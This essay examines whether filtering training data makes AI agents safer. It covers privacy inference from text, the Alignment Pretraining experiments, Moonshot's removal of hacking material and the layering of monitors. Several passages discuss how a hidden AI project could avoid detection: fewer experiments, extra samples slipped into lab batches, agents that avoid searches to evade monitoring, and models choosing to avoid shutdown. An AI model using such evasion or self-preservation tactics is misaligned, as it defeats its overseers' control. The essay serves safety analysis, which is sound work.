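Knowledge of people in general may not help an agent much with one particular person. titotal, who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, gives the example of an AI that chats with someone for a week and then has one chance to guess that person's password, which has at most ten characters. There are 26¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) ten-character passwords using only lowercase letters, and 62¹⁰ (about 8.4 × 10¹⁷) if capitals and digits are also allowed.

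A blind guess would be hopeless, but people don't choose passwords at random. The AI could rank them using

P(password | chat) ∝ P(password) × P(chat | password).

The first factor on the right is how likely people in general are to choose that password, which the AI could estimate from lists of leaked passwords. The second is how likely this conversation would be if the person had chosen that password. For example, if the person writes like a native English speaker, passwords with English words become more likely and those with Polish words less likely.

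Suppose the AI finds a note that says the password is the name of the person's first cat. General knowledge still helps, because some cat names are much more common than others. But the conversation would have gone almost the same way whatever the cat was called, so the second factor is nearly equal for every name and the ranking hardly changes. In titotal's case, even knowing the parents' taste would not help, because they adopted the cat from a stranger they met once, 20 years ago. The AI would have to know how that stranger liked to name cats. A more intelligent AI would face the same problem unless it found a record, such as an old photograph with the cat's name on the back.

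titotal also argues that the AI would need a model of the person's brain to calculate the second factor. Even if each of 100 billion neurons could only be on or off, and the person differed from a known template in just 1% of them, there would be 2 to the power of a billion possible brain states. A reply might also depend on things outside the brain, such as whether a car alarm had woken the person the night before. This rules out an exact calculation, but the AI may not need one, just as a chess program doesn't need to examine every game. The cat is the better argument, because the information is missing however much computing power the AI has.

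One reader replied that they had tried to guess a password about ten times in their life and had twice succeeded on the first try, though they admitted that selection effects weakened this evidence. Other people's passwords may also be easier to guess than titotal's. According to the online post *humans are insecure password generators*, existing programs can work out more than half of all passwords from the scrambled form that websites store, with no limit on the number of guesses. But even a program that knew exactly how common every password was could not guess the median person's in fewer than ten attempts. Knowing what people are like in general is therefore enough to find many passwords eventually, but usually not to guess a particular person's straight away.

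### What models can tell from ordinary text

titotal thought an AI could make good guesses about someone's native language, age, gender, race and education from a week of chat, but that it would learn less and less from further conversation. Models can already do much of this. In a 2024 study, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by real users of the website Reddit and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 named Melbourne, a city known for this unusual way of turning at a junction. *SPARC* (2026) describes the data as 520 profiles labelled with eight attributes, and says that the models did not rely on having memorised the text.

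Relatively simple models can pick up such clues too. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that they could use features such as word choice and tone to infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments that did not state them. People who try to remove sensitive details from their own messages have much the same difficulty as developers who filter training data. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that some users do this before they send a message to a chatbot, but that the work is tedious and they miss things.

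Information about an author can survive in a language model's internal state even when the text itself isn't passed on. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested this with comments that a language model wrote while playing 300 invented authors. A language model processed the comments, and a second program estimated each author's age from only some of the numbers in the processing model's internal state. Its average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age, and its estimate was closer than the median for 216 of the 300 authors. Real people's ages may be harder to estimate, since a model playing a 60-year-old may exaggerate stereotypes of how 60-year-olds write.

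Guesses like these depend on what is typical, so they fail for atypical people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models writing that went against the stereotype for its author's age. The models misjudged who had written what, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Formal writing often comes from older people, so a model that relies on this pattern will do well on average but still misjudge a 17-year-old who writes formally.

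None of these systems was ignorant of people. GPT-4 could place the hook turn because it had read about Melbourne's traffic, and the program that estimated ages had learned from texts by other authors whose ages it was given. An agent without such knowledge might notice that texts fall into groups with different vocabulary and sentence length, but it would have no obvious way to discover that one of those differences reflects age. These results show that a reader who already knows about people can learn a lot from a little text, but they are weak evidence that an agent could learn about people from scratch.

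### Removing what models read about AI

Some researchers have removed a smaller part of the human record, the writing about AI. They worry that a model may learn from stories and research papers how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that discussions of future superintelligent AI concentrate on what could go wrong, so a model that sees itself as superintelligent might behave as they describe.

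*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of such text. The filter looked for terms related to AI and for hostile non-human minds, such as the fictional computer HAL 9000, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The model trained on the filtered data still had some basic knowledge of AI. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. The misaligned action went against what the developers or users would want but would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid being switched off.

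On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. The unfiltered model did only slightly better than random choice, which would give 50%.

Adding text worked better than removing it. A model trained on unfiltered data, about 1% of which was artificial documents about AIs that behave well, chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions. The textbook result matters more because the documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. Adding documents about AIs that behave badly raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions.

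Much of the benefit remained after further training to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the unfiltered one after this further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already learned to represent it clearly.

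These tests measured how the models expected an AI to act, so they don't show whether the filtered model could have worked out the missing facts about AI. It might have reached some of the same choices without reading about AI, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, and ordinary stories about people contain plenty of deception and ambition.

A model is itself a source of information about AI, and no text filter can remove it. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could learn a good deal by examining its own design, because its code reflects its makers' choices. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites studies in which current models described some effects of their own training. In one, models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them more harmful, and their ratings changed again after researchers retrained them to behave well.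 Those models had learned from human text what "harmful" means. An agent kept ignorant of people might detect the same change in itself without knowing that anyone would object to it.

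## Does withholding information still make a capable agent safer?

Critics of data filtering have made their case mostly on online forums. Put together, their comments form an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People discovered the hazardous knowledge once, with nobody to teach them.
2. A capable enough model can do whatever those people did.
3. The skills it would need are the ones that make it useful, so developers can't remove them.
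4. Filtering will therefore fail as models become more capable.

In a discussion of why Anthropic had decided against relying on filters, one commenter stated the first premise, that a model could in principle re-derive any hazardous technology that already exists, since "humans did that once". The third premise comes from the reader who told O'Brien that a model might rebuild a missing subject from general physics and chemistry, using "the same circuits that make it useful in other contexts". The reader conceded that language models might never manage this, because they had been bad at innovation so far. That doubt is less convincing now that AI models have found proofs of famous open problems in mathematics.

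O'Brien has since accepted the conclusion, writing in autumn 2026 that strict filters might help temporarily but would stop working as models became more capable. O'Brien also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had made filtering look too good. The main reasons O'Brien gave, though, were that an attacker can fine-tune an open model on the missing subject or paste the relevant documents into the prompt, both of which are simpler than re-derivation.

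### What the discoverers had

The original discoveries took laboratory work as well as thought, with many failures and often decades of effort. In a harmless example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria on one of his dishes, but more than ten years passed before other scientists purified enough penicillin to treat a patient. To produce it in quantity, researchers in Illinois collected moulds from many places, and in 1943 they found one of the best on a melon from a local market. An agent could know all of chemistry and still not know which mould makes the most penicillin, because that depends on how the moulds evolved.

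In a discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one participant also guessed that filtering whole subjects out of the training data would probably make certain facts extremely hard for a model to learn, because people had learned those facts only through extensive experiments.

A modern agent would also have advantages that the discoverers lacked. It would start with decades of later science, and it would often know that the goal is achievable, since novels and news reports mention technologies without explaining them. Fleming's successors had to find out whether penicillin would work in people. An agent that knows a solution exists can keep going after failures that would have made the first researchers give up.

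The second premise is therefore true for some subjects and doubtful for others. A model can repeat the discoverers' reasoning without a laboratory, and that may be enough in mathematics and much of software. Where the discoverers relied on long trial and error, the model would need its own equipment or people willing to run the experiments.

### One skill, many uses

The third premise is partly right. A developer can't remove a model's ability to reason about chemistry and keep it good at chemistry. One commenter went further, claiming that a model could answer broad exam questions well enough only by "inventing the universe", so nobody could remove a hazardous subject completely without harming neighbouring ones. Another replied that no real model fits its data that well.

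But tasks that rely on the same skill can still differ in difficulty. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 while keeping its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The restricted model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor.

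Scores on other tests also suggest that one model can be better than another at coding but worse at hacking. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2. On ExploitGym, a security test, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7 and Astra 42.4. The two models differ in many other ways, so the missing data may explain only part of this pattern.

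Moonshot's comparison is also a poor test of how a model performs without hacking knowledge. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3. If K3's training data already covered hacking, K3.1 Pro started with that knowledge and merely had less practice.

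### Does filtering fail as models improve?

Even if all three premises held, they would not show when filtering fails. In the debate about Anthropic's decision, one commenter found it plausible that better models infer more of what a filter removed. Another answered that there was "seemingly no evidence" for this, and a third replied that a good argument is a kind of evidence.

Experiments so far suggest that withholding information has more effect on larger models, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But none tested an agent that can work on a problem for days.

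As Rathi and Radford pointed out, such an agent would at least have to reason at length, which gives its developers reasoning to monitor. A participant in the discussion of *Connecting the Dots* suggested that a second, cheaper model could read this reasoning and stop the first one when it reaches a forbidden subject. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the first model reaches its answer. It would also miss a model that had already inferred the fact during training, because that model would have no reasoning left to write down.

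### Why withhold what an agent can look up?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, raised a different objection on X. Anthropic had considered filtering out hazardous subjects in chemistry and biology but chose to rely on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for hazardous content. Wei wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. To make a model truly unhelpful on these subjects, Anthropic would probably have had to remove a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry. Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training.

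Anthropic had published a more favourable result in 2025, when the filter built by Chen and colleagues reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise making it less capable. A *Deep Ignorance* researcher welcomed Wei's statement but said that it left out what outsiders would need to judge it. Wei did not say, for example, how thorough the filters were, whether Anthropic had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. The researcher's own team had found that adding more general biology made up for most of the knowledge otherwise lost to filtering.

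Another commenter generalized Wei's point about tools. Even if a filter kept everything about the hazardous subject out of the model's weights without otherwise harming the model, an agent with a search engine could still find the information and use it. To prevent that, developers must either train the agent not to look or monitor what it does. The commenter argued that if they have a method that works, they no longer need the filter.

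That last step assumes that the other method never fails. If a monitor misses 5% of hazardous requests, and ignorance makes the model useless for 80% of those it misses, then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, of hazardous requests receive useful help. This is the usual argument for layering imperfect defences.

The calculation also assumes that the two defences fail independently, which they may not. If people who can get past the monitor also bring their own documents, the filter hardly affects them and the figure stays close to 5%. O'Brien's results illustrate both possibilities. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it handles a hazardous topic, gave some protection against documents in the prompt, whereas filtering gave none. But no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied documents.

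Withholding information can also make an agent easier to monitor. An agent that already knows a subject can use that knowledge without looking anything up, but one that doesn't has to run searches and open pages, which developers can log. One commenter noted that Wei's objection may not apply to an agent that wants to sabotage its developers' work or evade their monitoring. Such an agent would have to rely on what it already knows, since searching for ways to evade the monitor could give it away.

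Another reason O'Brien did not worry much about search in 2025 was that a person who can give a model the right documents can also read them, so the model seemed to add little. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of AI as a chatbot: "I know how to code, yet I still get tremendous uplift" from agents that run experiments day and night. An agent does work as well as providing information, and filtering its training data does not prevent it from doing that work once somebody supplies the missing facts.

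### Time, mistakes and being noticed

The physicist titotal gives a different reason why missing knowledge matters. In the essay that posed the band-gap problem, titotal also examined one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which a superintelligence secretly designs advanced nanotechnology and uses it to defeat humanity before anyone notices. titotal asked whether the AI could carry out each step within its first few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one step would fail this test, but stressed that the judgements about single steps were guesses.

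An AI that can't calculate the answer could still experiment, but titotal argues that this would be slower, more prone to error and easier to detect. A plan of days or weeks could take far longer, because the AI might have to rent a building, hire people, invent a cover story and ship samples between laboratories. It would also make mistakes, since it would have to act on approximations, and some mistakes can't be undone. Every experiment would give somebody a chance to notice. Heavy calculation could attract attention too. If a model spent half its computing power on a secret project, engineers might investigate why it was so slow, or replace it.

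A simple formula shows how much the number of experiments matters. If each one has a chance q of exposing the project, and these chances are independent, then the chance that n experiments all go unnoticed is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2%, a project that needs 200 experiments stays hidden less than 2% of the time. But if the agent chooses its experiments well enough to need only a sixth as many, the project stays hidden about half the time. Better reasoning therefore weakens this protection without removing it, as does any knowledge the filter missed that saves the agent some experiments.

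Critics answered that an adversary may find a route that titotal didn't consider. One drew a comparison with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove that a code is secure under certain assumptions, but attackers have broken such codes by measuring how long a computer takes to use the key, which the proof didn't cover. On this view, an AI faced with a proof that something is intractable would just look for a way around it. Another commenter remarked that Magnus Carlsen doesn't need to play mathematically perfect chess to beat an ordinary player.

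titotal replied that the first argument could defend any plan at all. Someone could claim that an AI might destroy the world within a minute of being switched on and, when shown that the proposed method is impossible, say that the AI would think of another. titotal thinks that people who believe a workable plan exists have to show one.

The burden of proof depends on what is being decided. titotal is right that a forecast of disaster needs a plausible route. But a developer who wants to rely on a safeguard needs some reason to think that no easy route remains, and a list of the routes people have thought of can't provide one if the agent reasons better than they do.

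The protection also depends on the kind of experiment and on whether anyone is monitoring for it. An agent can test software on its own computer without ordering anything or hiring anyone. An agent that already works in an automated laboratory might include a few extra samples in an ordinary batch. titotal suggested that monitoring for experiments by AIs could become an important part of AI safety. Without such monitoring, the need to experiment would slow an agent down but might not expose it.

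### Buying time

Even a safeguard that will eventually fail may be worth having for a few years. In an older forum post, someone with a background in computer security argued on these grounds for leaving hacking techniques out of training data. A model without that training would have to learn the techniques from the internet as it worked, or be clever enough to invent them. The author thought that models trained on the data would become dangerous before models without it could do either, so leaving it out could give safety researchers significant time.

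For computer security, much of that time has already passed. Agents now routinely search the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute has seen models do original security research, although those models had presumably learned about the subject in training. Later experiments also found small leaks can matter a great deal, whereas the author had expected an imperfect filter to be good enough because models learned so little from a few examples.

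How long a filter delays misuse also depends on other developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute has put open models four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If one company withholds a subject from its best model, people who want to misuse AI may therefore need to wait only until someone releases an equally capable open model without the filter. They may not need to wait at all, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is much weaker at most coding tasks, scored 85.7% on the hacking test where K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to ITHome.

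The risk of a company's own agent turning against it is different, because another company's release does not change what that agent learned in training. If the agent has no access to the outside world, withholding information could protect the company for as long as the agent can't infer that information itself.

Open models also can't be recalled once they are released. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A filter that resists attackers in 2026 would still have to resist them in 2030, when they will have the same weights but faster computers and better agents.

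### Four cases

How much withholding achieves depends on who is trying to get the knowledge.

| Case | What withholding achieves | What gets around it | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled user of an open model | A lot, if the user relies on what the model already knows | Documents in the prompt, or another model | Safeguards in other models |
| Skilled user with data for fine-tuning | A delay and a small extra cost | Fine-tuning | Limits on access to the data; training that slows relearning |
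| Agent with search | Little alone, but the agent has to look things up | Search results | Monitoring of searches and actions |
| Isolated agent that reasons better than human experts | Possibly a lot for contingent facts, little for mathematics and much of software | Re-derivation, or traces that the filter missed | No laboratory access; monitoring of its reasoning |

Filtering works best against unskilled users, who don't know which facts are missing and so may not know which documents to supply or whether the model's answers are nonsense. The largest open models are also hard to run at home. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to ITHome. Anyone who rents access from a company instead has to get past whatever checks it applies.

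Maiwald and colleagues found that a skilled user with the right data can undo filtering at little expense. They note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, but that is becoming less of an obstacle because an AI agent can write and run the training code. Methods like the one Glarou and Jaggi tested could slow relearning.

For an agent with search, filtering mainly supports the monitoring. If nobody reads the record of its searches, the filter achieves very little.

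The critics have in mind an isolated superhuman reasoner, which nobody has tested. Such an agent could probably re-derive much of what follows from the science it still has, but not contingent facts that left no trace in its training data. Whether this gap makes the agent safe depends on how much of the hazardous subject consists of such facts and whether the agent could succeed without them. The agent would also often know what it was missing, so people would have to be careful if it requested seemingly harmless measurements.

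### What withholding costs

Most people who ask about a dual-use subject have good reasons. Moonshot points out that open models can help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems. A model that is worse at finding flaws for an attacker is usually also worse at finding them for the software's owner.

Filtering out one subject also harms a model's performance on neighbouring ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of their largest model's training data, its performance on biology questions fell by about a third as much as its performance on medical ones. Even Rathi and Radford's token-level filter somewhat reduced performance on neighbouring subjects.

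Some subjects are also hard to withhold because good behaviour depends on them. A participant in the discussion of *Connecting the Dots* observed that an agent generally has to know the law to obey it. One researcher who experimented with removing text about AI did not expect to recommend it in practice, because a model that had never read about AI going wrong would be a poor assistant for safety researchers and might mislead governments and the public about the risks.

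Developers could reduce these drawbacks by offering two models. The researcher who questioned Wei's statement suggested training a model on filtered data and then making a copy that also learns the removed material. Nearly everyone would use the first, while biologists and other specialists could register for the second. The developer would have to protect the second model from theft. Developers could also train narrower models from the start. According to a comment on O'Brien's thread, the MP Sarah Edwards asked at a British parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why developers need to train models on "everything in the world entirely" if the public sector will use them for specific tasks.

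Withholding information also creates a political risk, which is harder to reduce. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn that governments and companies can use safety methods to control what people learn. Of the methods they compare, filtering requires the most computing power and expertise but changes a model most deeply. They cite a 2024 report that Chinese AI companies were removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. Western models have also censored themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because much of the public text in that language had already been censored.

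Filtering may suit a censor better than a safety team. A safety team mostly wants to remove scientific and technical knowledge, some of which a strong reasoner could derive again. A censor wants to remove events, such as a massacre or a protest. Whether these happened is a contingent fact, which a model can't deduce unless the censor has left some trace. Prompts can sometimes get a model to reveal what its developers trained it to conceal, and Ball and Hackemann note that some people regard this as a safeguard of free access to information, but such prompts would not help if the model had never learned the fact.

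Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue. They propose that developers disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests for missing information. They also want many competing developers, so that no single one decides what information goes into everyone's models. Disclosure is harder for hazardous subjects, because a public list of everything a filter removed would show an attacker which documents to collect. Auditors could check the list in private, but the public would then have to trust them.
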